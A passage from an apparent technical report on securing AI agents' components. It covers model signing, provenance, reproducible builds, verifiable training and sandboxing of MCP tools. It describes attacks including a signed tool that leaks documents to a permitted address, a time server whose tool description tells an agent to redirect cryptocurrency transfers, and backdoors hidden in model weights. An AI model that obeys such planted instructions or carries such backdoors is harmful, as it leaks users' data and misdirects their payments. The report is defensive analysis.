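Publishers can sign models with Sigstore, an ordinary certificate or their own key pair. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends Sigstore, partly because its public log would expose an insider who secretly signed a model in the company's name, but only if someone at the company monitors the log.

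A checkpoint is simpler to verify than a package in that it is normally a fixed set of files, whereas installing a calculator package may bring in 50 others, each with its own publisher and perhaps no provenance. But any change to the checkpoint's files breaks their link to the original signature. If the company compresses Granite or merges an adapter into it, it has to sign the new files itself and record how it made them.

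### Recording how the weights were made

A signature on a finished checkpoint covers only the files. *OMS model signature and other attestations* (ralphbean) distinguishes it from SLSA provenance, which describes how the model was built, and from a bill of materials, which lists what went into it, such as training datasets, base models and software.

A package's provenance can point to one commit that anyone can read. A trained model's source is its data, training code, settings and base model, and publishers often keep some of these private. The two main formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, can describe a model's ancestry but don't verify it cryptographically, according to a draft that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. A publisher can put a bill of materials into a signed statement, as ralphbean notes, but the signature shows only who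 made the claims, so a dishonest publisher could sign a list that leaves out poisoned training examples.

A more useful record would contain a hash of each training file, the training code, the base checkpoint and the finished weights. If the service that ran the training signed this record, the publisher couldn't later present a cleaner dataset as the one it had used. An auditor would still need access to the data to know what the hashes stood for. Sharif's draft proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to each model output, but it is not a standard.

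There appears to be no published count of how many packages or models carry such evidence in 2026. Models are probably behind packages, because npm adds provenance to many packages automatically, while a model's publisher has to decide to sign. HiddenLayer, which helped write the model signing specification, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labels the signing library "alpha", meaning an early version.

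### A genuine signature on a malicious tool

On September 9, 2026, an attacker released a malicious version of @dforge-core/dforge-mcp, an npm package containing an MCP server. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attacker used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes and could already change the project's source code. The attacker altered the release instructions so that the project's own build system published the new version, which remained the latest release for just under 36 minutes.

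The package's provenance was valid and accurately identified the attacker's commit. The security company CloudSEK, which investigated the attack, concluded, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." Even a build at SLSA's third level would have passed, because nobody tampered with the build. The highest level of SLSA's separate track for source code requires a second person to review each change. That might have stopped this attacker, who apparently had only one maintainer's access. The provenance was still of some use afterwards, because it preserved public evidence of which commit had introduced the malware.

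In that case, an intruder misused an honest project's identity. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, instead studied a publisher that signs hostile code with its own key. They built an MCP tool that uses an outside service to read text from scanned documents. The tool works, but it also keeps documents from earlier calls and adds them to later requests. In their example, it sends an employee salary sheet to a service that should receive only an invoice.

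The signature was valid in every trial because it covered the hostile lines along with the rest of the code. The tool also leaked data in all three trials under each of seven configurations of MCPGuard-Dynamic, Meta's software for restricting what tools can reach. It can stop a tool from contacting an unapproved address, but this tool used an approved one.

Three trials per configuration are enough here because the tool always ran the same code and the defence wasn't designed to inspect what the tool sent, though they would be a small sample for an unpredictable attack. The experiment shows that a company can fully verify a tool's origin and still install one that steals data, but it doesn't measure how often real publishers release such tools. A calculator that gives one supplier the wrong total could likewise have a genuine signature from its author.

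### Plugin4Shell

Coding agents install plugins (bundles of skills, tools and scripts) from marketplaces. Red Hat (2026) warned in August that Claude Code plugin updates had no version pinning or content hash, so reinstalling a plugin fetched whatever was in the repository at the time. Careful marketplaces avoid this by reviewing one commit and pinning the plugin to it. In September, AIR, the company that tested the Stitch skill, reported that pinning could fail too.

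AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes the same mistake in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned commit but didn't check that the files it received belonged to that commit. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would report that it had installed the pinned version. Since Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, an attacker could replace an installed, harmless plugin without the user doing anything.

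AIR reported the flaw to the vendors in June. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 of Claude Code and OpenAI in version 0.146.0 of Codex. Microsoft had not released a fix for the Copilot client when AIR published its findings on September 17, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. A marketplace couldn't fully solve the problem, because the missing check belonged in the agent.

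Plugin4Shell is a serious flaw because it affected users who had followed the usual advice to review a version and pin it. AIR calls it the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which is an overstatement because postmark-mcp had reached agents through npm a year earlier.

### A repository name with a new owner

The second failure was in npm's trusted publishing. When a maintainer authorized a GitHub repository to release a package, npm recorded the repository's name. GitHub's identity tokens contain permanent numbers for the repository and its owner, but npm didn't check them. If the maintainer later renamed, moved or deleted the repository, someone else could take the old name and publish the package.

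Bloom Security found more than 1,500 packages exposed in this way. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that they had over ten million downloads in total and more than a million a month. That averages only several hundred a month each, so most were probably minor packages. The flaw also affected a package only if its authorized repository had never published a version of it, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

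Bloom demonstrated the whole attack on its own package. The resulting release had valid provenance, which identified the attacker's repository by the name the maintainer had once used. A user who compared only names could have accepted it. Saraf and Balassiano had found the same weakness in abandoned account names on Hugging Face. In both cases, a permanent identifier would have revealed the change of owner.

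GitHub, which owns npm, received Bloom's report on June 6 and announced a fix on October 2. An authorization now expires after 48 hours unless the repository publishes a version, and the first successful release ties the authorization to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub didn't say in its statement whether it also tied older authorizations to permanent identities, and Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

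Agents install software too quickly for people to realistically check its provenance by hand. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that Bloom blocked one customer's agent as it tried to install an affected package. Provenance can protect such users only if their software compares every package with an approved identity and refuses any that don't match.

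### Checking a component while it runs

If the company stores a checkpoint on its own machine, it can hash the files each time it loads them. A matching hash shows that the software starts from the approved weights, but not that the weights stay intact in memory, where Rowhammer can change them, or that the inference software uses the right settings. The company can do the same for a local package, but it also has to hash the dependencies and the Python interpreter.

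With a remote tool, the company can hash only what the server sends, not the code. Molecule AI, which makes an agent platform, plans to have authors sign their tools' definitions and to reject a connection when a tool's schema hash has changed since the last verified session. That would prevent an operator from changing a tool's inputs unnoticed, but the operator could still change the code behind an identical definition. Someone can prove that a local tool mishandles data by rerunning the signed release, as Aun and colleagues do, but nobody outside the operator's company can rerun a remote server's code.

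A hosted model, which the customer rents over the internet, presents a similar problem with much larger consequences. The customer knows the model by a name such as "version 3" and has to trust that the provider hasn't replaced, compressed or modified the weights behind it. Sharif's draft notes that no production system signs individual outputs in a way that ties them to a particular model version.

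### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation could give the customer of a hosted model better evidence. Some processors, including recent ones from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, can run software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's administrator can't normally read or alter. As the environment starts, the hardware hashes the software loaded into it. The customer sends a random number, and the hardware returns a report containing that number and the hashes, signed with a key that the manufacturer certifies. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old report.

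To cover the model, the software inside the environment also has to hash the weights and include the result in the report. The customer then needs to know which hashes to expect. A provider could publish the hash without revealing the weights, which would let customers confirm that today's model is the same one that ran yesterday or that an outside auditor examined.

The report also doesn't reveal attacks that exploit a flaw in the software after it starts. It protects a customer only if the encrypted connection ends inside the environment. Otherwise, the provider could obtain a report from one machine and send the customer's invoices to another.

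Attacks that use physical access are harder to prevent. In October 2025, a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that recovered an Intel attestation key with equipment costing less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can sign a false report that passes the customer's check. The attack requires access to the server's hardware, which an ordinary criminal would find difficult to get but the provider already has. Hardware attestation therefore protects better against an intruder or a dishonest administrator working remotely than against a provider determined to deceive its customers.

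### Evidence for the three calculators

The company can hash all three forms of its calculator. They differ more in what a signed record could tell the company about their origin:

| Evidence | A: Python tool | B: circuit in a checkpoint | C: adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files to hash | The package and all its dependencies | The merged checkpoint | The adapter and IBM's checkpoint |
| Available signatures | The author's or build service's | The stranger's, since IBM's wouldn't match the merged files | The stranger's for the adapter and IBM's for the base |
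| What provenance should identify | The source commit and build instructions | The program, the compiler, its other inputs and IBM's checkpoint | The training data, code, settings and IBM's checkpoint |
| What the company can read in that source | The code that runs | The program that the compiler translated | The examples, but not the procedure the model learned from them |

Form A has the best prospects, because registries already produce the necessary records and the source is readable. If the calculator's author uses trusted publishing from a public repository, the company can trace the installed file to a commit and audit that commit. If the author uploads the package by hand, the company may have little more than a hash.

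Form B comes with weaker evidence of its origin than it could. IBM announced in 2025 that it was signing its Granite 4.0 checkpoints, but a stranger who merges a circuit into Granite breaks the link to that signature. If the stranger instead published the circuit as a separate file, as Sah's sidecar version does, the company could verify Granite against IBM's signature and the circuit against its own provenance. Compilation takes seconds and uses a known set of inputs, so a public build service could plausibly run it and sign a record much like that of an ordinary package.

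With form C, the company can keep IBM's signed checkpoint, but the adapter's origin is harder to document. Its author probably trained it on private or rented GPUs, so the only record may be the author's own account. For arithmetic, a list of training examples would be unusually informative, because a short program could check that every answer is correct and that no supplier's name appears. But a signature from the author wouldn't prove that the adapter was trained on exactly those examples. The company would have to trust whoever ran the training or repeat it.

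## Reproducing a component from its source

A signed build record still requires the company to trust the machine that made the build. A reproducible build removes that need, because others can rebuild the component from the same source and compare hashes. If an attacker tampers with the official build, its hash won't match theirs, and a single honest rebuilder can detect the difference.

*What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (Cannon, 2026) gives the example of SolarWinds, a maker of network management software. Attackers inserted malware while the company's systems were building an update, so the source code stayed clean and SolarWinds signed the infected update.

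Rebuilding a component from its source detects only changes made between the source and the product. A rebuild would have exposed the malicious Mistral AI release on PyPI, but not the malicious version of dforge-mcp, which came from a commit in the project's own repository. Levsen (2026) points out in *reproduce.debian.net* that insecure software stays insecure even when it is built reproducibly.

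### Debian's progress

Two builds of the same source often differ for trivial reasons, usually because the build writes timestamps or the name of the folder where it ran into the file. Debian, a Linux distribution with tens of thousands of packages, has spent more than ten years removing such differences. It also records the tools used to build each package and their versions. A rebuilding server uses this record to recreate the build environment, builds the package again and compares the result with the file that Debian distributes.

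Levsen reported these shares of successfully reproduced packages in May 2026:

| Part of Debian | Packages for ordinary PCs | Packages for any processor |
|---|---|---|
| Forky, the next version | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| Trixie, the current version | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Security updates for Trixie | 82.7% | 82.9% |

Security updates do worst, although there are few of them, and fewer than 20 source packages caused the failures in each column.

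A separate stress test deliberately changes the build conditions to find hidden causes of variation. In an older snapshot by Reproducible Builds, the project behind much of this work, 96.3% of Forky's source packages for PCs passed. Gevers (2026) argues in *bits from the release team* that the ordinary rebuild matters more to users because it checks the files they install.

Since May 9, 2026, Debian's software has kept new packages out of the next version if they don't reproduce, and existing packages if they used to reproduce but no longer do. Maintainers can ask for exceptions.

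The protection also depends on people rebuilding packages. Levsen counts five or six rebuilding servers for Debian and wants more, so that users don't have to trust only his.

### When the compiler is compromised

If everyone uses the same compiler, a rebuild can't expose a backdoor that the compiler inserts. Ken Thompson explained why in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He described a compiler altered to add a secret password when it compiled the login program, and to add both alterations to the new compiler when it compiled its own source code.

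Thompson could then delete the alterations from the source, and every later compiler built with the compromised one would still contain them. Anyone who rebuilt the login program with that compiler would get an identical file with the same secret password.

In 2005, David A. Wheeler published a practical answer called diverse double-compiling. To check a suspect compiler A, an auditor needs its source code and an unrelated compiler, T.

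1. The auditor compiles A's source with T. The result, A₁, is a different file from A because T generates different machine code, but it should behave as A's source prescribes.
2. The auditor compiles A's source again, this time with A₁, to get A₂.
3. The auditor compares A₂ with the file that A produces from its own source.

If A corresponds to its source, A and A₁ follow the same instructions, so they should turn the same source into identical files. If the files match, A does correspond to its source, unless T contains a matching backdoor. The auditor still has to read the source, and the method works only if A always gives the same output for the same input. Wheeler later applied the method to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers.

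### Rebuilding the Python tool

Python packages have no equivalent of Debian's system. Cannon, a longtime Python developer, writes that PyPI lacks a defined way to do reproducible builds. He thinks the community could add one without any work from the people who upload packages. Recording the build tools would be useful even where a rebuild isn't exact, because users could then find every package built with a tool that later turned out to be compromised.

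The company's calculator is easy to reproduce because it is a few lines of Python, which need no compilation. The installable package is just an archive of the source files plus some metadata. A rebuild may have different timestamps or file order, but the auditor compares the files line by line, so neither difference affects the result.

A dependency that contains compiled C code is harder to reproduce because the result can change with the compiler, its settings and the libraries on the build machine. The company therefore has to pin the dependencies and build tools to exact versions. Otherwise, a rebuild next month may fetch newer versions and differ from the original even though nobody has tampered with it, and nobody will investigate mismatches if they are normal.

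### Recompiling the circuit

In form B, the source consists of the arithmetic program, the compiler, IBM's checkpoint, the tokenizer's data and the calibration values. A compiler that makes no random choices always produces the same weights from these inputs. Sah's automatic compiler takes only seconds, so anyone with the inputs can easily repeat the compilation.

Granite's 81 calibration values take up 324 bytes. Sah measured them by running the model on 48 short texts. Someone who rebuilds the circuit and measures them again on another graphics processor may get slightly different values, which would give the circuit a different hash. The seller can avoid this by publishing the values.

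The compiler also calculates constants such as e^(kΔ), and math libraries sometimes return values that differ in the last digit. A rebuilder should therefore use the same library versions as the seller.

Sah lists hashes for the base checkpoints, the calibration files and the finished circuits. The tests on other machines ran the finished circuits without recompiling them, so identical recompilation is reasonable to expect but not yet demonstrated.

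Thompson's attack applies here too, because the Python interpreter or numerical library that runs the circuit compiler could contain a backdoor. To test for one, an auditor can run the same circuit compiler on two systems whose Python and libraries come from separate builds. If the weights match, an attacker could have altered them only by compromising both systems in the same way. Comparing the outputs of two different circuit compilers wouldn't work, because different compilers produce different weights even without a backdoor. Sah's handmade Granite circuit, for example, has 1.33 million nonzero weights, while the automatic version has 1.07 million.

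None of this reproduces Granite itself. To do that, an outsider would need IBM's training data, code and settings, and the computing power to retrain the model. The rebuild therefore uses IBM's checkpoint as a fixed input, identified by its hash. The inability to reproduce Granite affects all three forms of the calculator.

### Regenerating an adapter from its description

Zhang and colleagues' adapters are easier to reproduce than adapters trained on examples, because a model generates their weights in a single forward pass. This model reads the original description and a pseudo-program. If the developer saves the pseudo-program and both users have the same version of the model, only rounding can make the weights differ.

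But that model is itself a trained compiler. If it had a backdoor, every adapter it regenerated could have it too. Wheeler's test can't be carried out because there is no readable source to use. A second, independently trained compiler wouldn't help, since it would generate a different adapter from the same description.

### Why training rarely repeats exactly

In form C, whoever repeats the training needs the author's examples in the same order, because each example changes the weights that the next one acts on. A random seed, the number that starts a random number generator, usually determines this order and the adapter's initial weights. An author can easily record the seed and the order, but rounding is harder to control.

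Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, the whole numbers just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴) are two apart, so the format can't store 16,777,217. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again. With two 1s to add, the result depends on the order:

(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216

16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

Sah gives a more extreme case. Starting from 16,777,216, adding 1 a hundred times and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0 instead of 100.

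A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of small tasks and combines the partial sums. Processors with different numbers of computing units split the work differently, and delays in reading memory can also change the order of addition. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, tested the effect on three types of Nvidia processor. With the same software, seed and deterministic settings, training repeated exactly on one type of processor but produced different weights on another. Each tiny difference affects the next training step, so the weights diverged further as training continued. These models can have similar overall accuracy but give different answers to particular questions.

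An honest adapter and an honest attempt to repeat it can therefore have different hashes. A mismatch would then be no evidence of tampering.

### Proof-of-learning

One response, which Jia and colleagues proposed in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), is to accept small differences. The trainer saves checkpoints, and a verifier repeats some of the training between them. The record passes if the verifier's weights end up close enough to the saved ones.

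Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to let a model's owner prove that they had trained it. A thief might construct a false training record for a stolen model, and the scheme relied on this taking at least as much computation as honest training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) showed that it takes less. Its attacks produced false records with a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed, and they worked across different verification settings. The paper concludes that nobody can make this kind of verification provably robust without a better understanding of how training works.

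This is a serious problem for the company, because a dishonest author could use a false record to hide how the adapter was made. The records are also large. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that saving the weights of GPT-2, a small language model with 117 million parameters, would take 2.78 gigabytes per training step.

### Repeating training exactly

Srivastava and colleagues instead removed the differences between processors, so that an auditor could demand identical weights. Calculating in a more precise format and then rounding is not enough, because two slightly different results can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. In one of their examples, adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32-bit precision and rounding the total to 16 bits gives 23.390625 in one order and 23.375 in another.

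Their solution is for the trainer to record which way such borderline numbers went.

1. The trainer calculates in 64-bit and rounds each layer's results to 32-bit. When a result is close to a rounding boundary, the trainer records whether it went up or down.
2. At regular intervals, the trainer hashes the weights. A tree of further hashes combines these into one top hash that covers the whole run.
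3. The auditor repeats the training on another type of processor and follows the recorded direction for borderline results.
4. The auditor compares the two top hashes. If they differ, a search down the tree finds the first interval in which the weights diverged.

This method reproduced two training runs exactly on every pairing of the three processor types. One run trained an image model with 23 million parameters from scratch, and the other fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. The team had to write its own version of one step in GPT-2's training because a standard random function gave inconsistent results even with the same seed.

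Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The rounding record for GPT-2 took about 18 to 20 megabytes per step. Most of the record was unnecessary, since the auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step on average, but nobody could predict which ones.

A cryptographic proof would let the company verify the training without having an auditor repeat it, but this is much slower. One recent system needed 22 minutes for a single training step on a batch of 16 images, compared with six seconds for Srivastava's method on a similar model.

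Granite has about 30 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and Srivastava and colleagues didn't test training spread over many machines, which is how developers train large models. So their results are weak evidence that anyone could repeat Granite's training. An adapter's training would be much easier to repeat. Sah's took only 400 steps, and at GPT-2's rate the rounding record for those steps would be about seven gigabytes, though Granite's would be larger.

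The company may not need the rounding record. If the adapter's author names the type of processor used, the company can rent the same type and repeat the training with the same software, seed and data. Srivastava's evidence suggests that deterministic settings should then give identical weights. The author has to plan for this before training, since the details may be gone afterwards.

A dishonest author would still have some control over the final model. If n results are borderline for a given auditor's processor, the author can choose among up to 2ⁿ rounding patterns and keep the model they like best. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this wouldn't let the author insert an arbitrary backdoor, because every choice still has to follow from the agreed data, but they leave open exactly what it would allow. Hiding a backdoor in the starting weights would be simpler. If the author supplies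 these weights as a file instead of generating them from a seed, the file could contain a backdoor that survives training.

### When identical weights give different answers

The inference software can change the result even when the weights are identical. Sah ran the same Granite circuit on 600 problems on two machines. It got all 600 right on an Apple computer and 598 right on an Nvidia A100. The Qwen circuit got all 600 right on both.

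Both runs used BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two or three decimal digits. Between 64 and 128, the numbers it can store are 0.5 apart, which is enough to cause a carry error. In one of Sah's tests, this made the circuit calculate −348 × 29 as −9,082 instead of −10,092.

The number of requests a server handles together can also affect the result, because it changes the order of additions. The unmodified Granite solved 41 of 60 school mathematics problems when it received them one at a time and 42 when it received eight at once. Sah also traces one wrong product, 49,760 instead of 59,760, to the padding the software adds when combining requests of different lengths. On a busy server, a total could therefore depend on other users' requests.

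Engineers can prevent this, but the model runs more slowly. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model the same question 1,000 times at the most predictable output setting and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests arrived together, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

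Sah tested the circuits under several other settings:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Circuit in 32-bit | Corrected all five multiplications that rounding had spoiled in BF16 |
| Circuit in FP16, another 16-bit format | Produced invalid numbers until Sah limited the largest weights |
| Circuit's weights cut to 8 bits | Failed, with an error of 37.4 |
| Circuit's weights cut to 4 bits | Failed, with an error of 81.0 |
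| Rest of the model cut to 8 or 4 bits, circuit in 32-bit | Circuit worked |
| Fast-math options | Unsupported |
| Two common ways of speeding up the model's calculations | Circuit worked |

The 8-bit and 4-bit versions failed because the circuit relies on a series of weights, each e^0.55, or about 1.73, times the one before. Weights 11 places apart differ by a factor of more than 400. An 8-bit format has only 127 levels on either side of zero, so if two such weights share one scale, the smaller one rounds to zero.

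Keeping the circuit in 32-bit while compressing everything else avoids this and, with 4-bit weights, reduces Granite's memory use to 4.60 gibibytes. But 4-bit compression also lowered the language model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 75.5% to 65.0%, while 8-bit compression left it at 75.0%.

Fast-math options break the circuit for a different reason. To switch a gate off, the circuit feeds it a large negative number, around −307. The SiLU function then divides by 1 + e³⁰⁷, which is too large for the 32-bit format, so it becomes infinity and the result is exactly zero. Fast-math options let software approximate such calculations or assume that infinities never occur, so the gate's output may no longer be exactly zero.

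For forms B and C, reproducing the function therefore takes more than reproducing the file. The company also has to record the number format, the software version and settings, and the processor type. If any of these changes, it should rerun a set of known sums. Form A largely avoids this problem because Python adds whole numbers exactly on every machine.

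## Limiting what a bad component can do

Audits can miss things, and neither a valid signature nor an exact rebuild makes hostile code safe. The company therefore also has to limit in advance what its calculator could do if it were hostile.

### Confining a tool

An agent's host normally starts a local MCP server as a separate process under the user's account. The operating system normally stops the server from reading the host's memory, but lets it connect to any address and open any file the user can open, including any that hold passwords. Running the server as a separate process still helps, because code inside the host's own process has no barrier between it and the host. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) tests permission checks for agents' tools but excludes malicious code in the same process, since that code could bypass the checks.

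A container gives a process its own restricted view of the machine. An operator can let the process read one folder, pass it selected settings and use a firewall to limit which addresses it can contact. WebAssembly, the instruction set that Percepta's machine interprets, can be stricter. A WebAssembly program starts with no access to anything and can only call functions that the host gives it. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) describes a system that gives sandboxed programs a single such function, and every outside action has to go through it. A calculator needs none, because it only receives two numbers and returns a third.

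Neither kind of sandbox filters what the tool returns. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes software that runs MCP tools in WebAssembly and then traces whether the contents of files or settings end up in the text the model reads.

A calculator on someone else's server can't read the company's files either, but its operator sees every number the agent sends.

### What a container stops

Most tools need far more access than a calculator does. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) used language models to work out which permissions 296 popular MCP servers need. It found that 83.1% need to connect to the network, 79.6% to read settings that often include secret keys, 74.1% to read files and 49.3% to write them.

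AgentBound gives each server a list of permissions, modelled on Android's, and runs it in a container that blocks everything else. To check the automatically generated lists, two of the researchers wrote their own for 48 servers, and the two versions agreed on 787 of 816 entries. Most of the differences were permissions missing from the generated lists, and a missing permission is more likely to break a tool than to endanger its user.

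The researchers wrote a server that tries to steal the user's login key. Without a container, it succeeded. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. With file access also blocked, it couldn't read the key.

Bühler and colleagues then tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. They report that it prevented all nine attacks that needed a forbidden resource, including one by a map server that secretly switched from Google's address to an attacker's. At least five of the 14 attacks needed no forbidden resource and got through.

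One of these five came from a server that tells the time. Its description included an instruction for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different tool. The server needed hardly any permissions to do this, and a calculator tool could do the same even in the strictest sandbox.

The protection added less than half a second to server startup and an average of at most 0.6 milliseconds to each later operation. But AgentBound installs a package before it closes the firewall, so malware that runs during installation would have a network connection, though it would still be inside the container. A flaw in the container software could also let an attacker escape.

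### Data sent to a permitted address

A firewall can't tell whether a request to a permitted address contains the right data. Aun and colleagues wrote 51 attack cases in which signed tools do their job but also leak documents, and ran each case three times under several defences:

| Defence | Runs that leaked data |
|---|---|
| Signature check only | 114 of 153 (74.5%) |
| Signature check and labels on what tools return | 108 of 153 (70.6%) |
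| The above and limits on files and addresses | 51 of 153 (33.3%) |
| The above and a new process for every call | 15 of 153 (9.8%) |
| Separate copies of the tool for different destinations | 0 of 153 |

In another test, a language model wrote hostile versions of a note-reading tool. A list of permitted addresses stopped all 71 versions that sent data to an attacker's server, but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted address.

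The table's last row shows their own defence, germline execution. It keeps a clean process that has loaded the tool but never held user data, and makes disposable copies of that process for each call. If a call involves two destinations that may receive different documents, each is handled by a separate copy of the process that holds only the documents allowed for that destination. The hidden code still runs, but it has no other documents to leak. Calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds.

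The zero comes from attacks that the team wrote itself. The team also proves a general guarantee under stated assumptions, such as correct document labels. The method can't copy a remote tool, and it doesn't stop harmful requests that contain no secrets, such as a command to delete something. A wrong total contains no secrets either, so the method wouldn't stop a malicious calculator from returning one.

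### Treating returned text as data

Information-flow control limits what an agent may do after it has read something untrustworthy. The host labels each piece of data with how much to trust it and who may read it. Anything the agent produces from several pieces gets the most restrictive combination of their labels. The host checks the labels before each tool call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a policy that lets data leave only if every recipient may read it.

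Applied strictly, this soon leaves an agent unable to act, because everything it writes after reading one untrusted email counts as untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that avoids some of this by storing untrusted results in variables. The agent's model receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to another tool without reading the contents. If the agent's next step depends on the contents, a second model with no tools reads them and can be restricted to a short answer, such as yes or no.

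Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either. But the checks also reduced the share of tasks the ordinary agent completed when it wasn't under attack, from 98.8% to 37.5% for banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% for messaging. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than the ordinary agent.

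Those attack figures come from GPT-4o, an old model. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that every model it tested resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks without any such checks, so the benchmark no longer shows how much the checks help. But the same paper notes that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

A warning in the prompt is a poor substitute for a check enforced by software. In a small test in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an attack designed to email out secret data succeeded in all five trials when a warning was the only protection. It failed in all five when the software blocked any email the agent wrote after taking in both untrusted input and sensitive data.

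Label checks have gaps of their own:

- FIDES treats tool descriptions as trusted, so it doesn't cover a description like the one on the time server.
- Its confidentiality guarantee ignores leaks through the agent's choices, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out. An agent that sends one of two harmless emails depending on a secret reveals something about the secret.
- A tool can return data it kept from an earlier call. When Aun and colleagues tried this on a similar system, CaMeL, it labelled a private email as public.

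For a calculator, the company can simply write the tool's description itself and have the host reject any result that isn't a whole number. A whole number below a million carries about 20 bits of information, which is too little for an instruction in English, though the tool can still return a wrong total.

### Permission for each call

The host can also check every call against an explicit grant of who may use which tool on which resource. In Liu's design, neither a tool's description nor a user's click on "approve" can create a missing grant. Liu built two independent versions, and both blocked all 18 scripted violations and completed all 25 legitimate workflows. In 24 live AgentDojo tasks, a DeepSeek model achieved the attacker's goal four times without the checks and never with them. As with firewalls, sensitive text could still leave in a permitted call.

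Acharya and Gupta compared 12 existing defences with a list of 23 kinds of attack and concluded that none covers more than 34% of the list. They estimate that their own combination would cover 91%. Both figures come from matching the defences' designs to attack categories, not from running attacks, but the measured results also suggest that a company needs several layers of defence.

### Why weights are harder to confine

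All these defences rely on a boundary between the tool and the agent, where the host can inspect inputs and outputs. A function in the weights has no such boundary and can influence any request the model makes. The host can inspect only the finished request, as with the hidden tool calls that Pallakonda and colleagues trained into their models.

A merged circuit or adapter has the same permissions as the model that contains it. The company can run a Python calculator in a sandbox without restricting the agent's other tools, but it can't deny email access to a merged component without denying it to the whole model.

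FIDES doesn't solve this problem, because Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trustworthy. Its checks can block a call if the agent has read something untrusted. A model with a backdoor could request a payment before reading anything untrusted, and the labels would give the host no reason to refuse.

*APPA* (2026) makes the opposite assumption, that the model may request any call. Software outside the model checks each request against rules about the data's labels, earlier events and required approvals. The model's weights can't switch such rules off, so the rules would protect the company in all three forms. The company could remove the agent's shell access, allow payments only to accounts in the supplier database and require a person to approve large ones.

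But these limits apply to the model as a whole. The agent's job is to pay invoices, so an adder in its weights can influence payments too. Permission rules also can't catch a wrong total. Checking the total would require a second calculator outside the model, which would make the one inside unnecessary.

Sah's sidecar version comes closest to an exception. In each forward pass, it calculates the circuit's values separately from the language model's. The two parts still share the factor used to rescale these values, and the circuit adds its answer to the model's output scores. In Granite, that answer affects only the scores of the 1,110 tokens that represent numbers.

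Enforcing this limit in software would stop a hostile circuit from spelling out a tool's name. The circuit could still change the digits of an amount or an account number as the model wrote them. It could probably also garble the model's language by making its own numbers huge, because the rescaling would then shrink everything else. Sah built the sidecar to save memory, not as a security barrier.

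### What each form can reach

The table assumes a hostile calculator, a sandbox without flaws, and weight files in a format that doesn't run code. Its entries are inferred from the permissions in each setting, not measured.

| Form and setting | Give a wrong total? | Read credentials? | Misuse email and shell tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the user's full rights | Yes | Yes | Yes, by running programs itself or by misleading the agent |
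| A, in a sandbox with no network | Yes | No | Only if the agent obeys hostile text |
| A, in the same sandbox, with the company's own description and only numbers accepted | Yes | No | Only by giving a wrong number |
| B or C, in an agent with email and shell tools | Yes | Yes, through the shell | Yes, by requesting calls |
| B or C, in a model with no tools | Yes | No | No |

A sandbox greatly limits what form A can affect without restricting the rest of the agent. To limit forms B and C as much, the company would have to remove the agent's tools, and the agent could then no longer pay anyone.

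The last row also depends on who reads the model's output. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that relies on an isolated model like this, with no tools and no way to affect anything outside. SPA labels the output according to the model's inputs, but a model with hostile weights could write a hostile instruction even when all its inputs are trustworthy. That may do little harm if a person reads the output, but if another agent acts on it, the result could resemble the experiments by Krčo and colleagues, in which intact agents acted on a compromised model's transcripts. The company should therefore label everything from such a model as untrusted.

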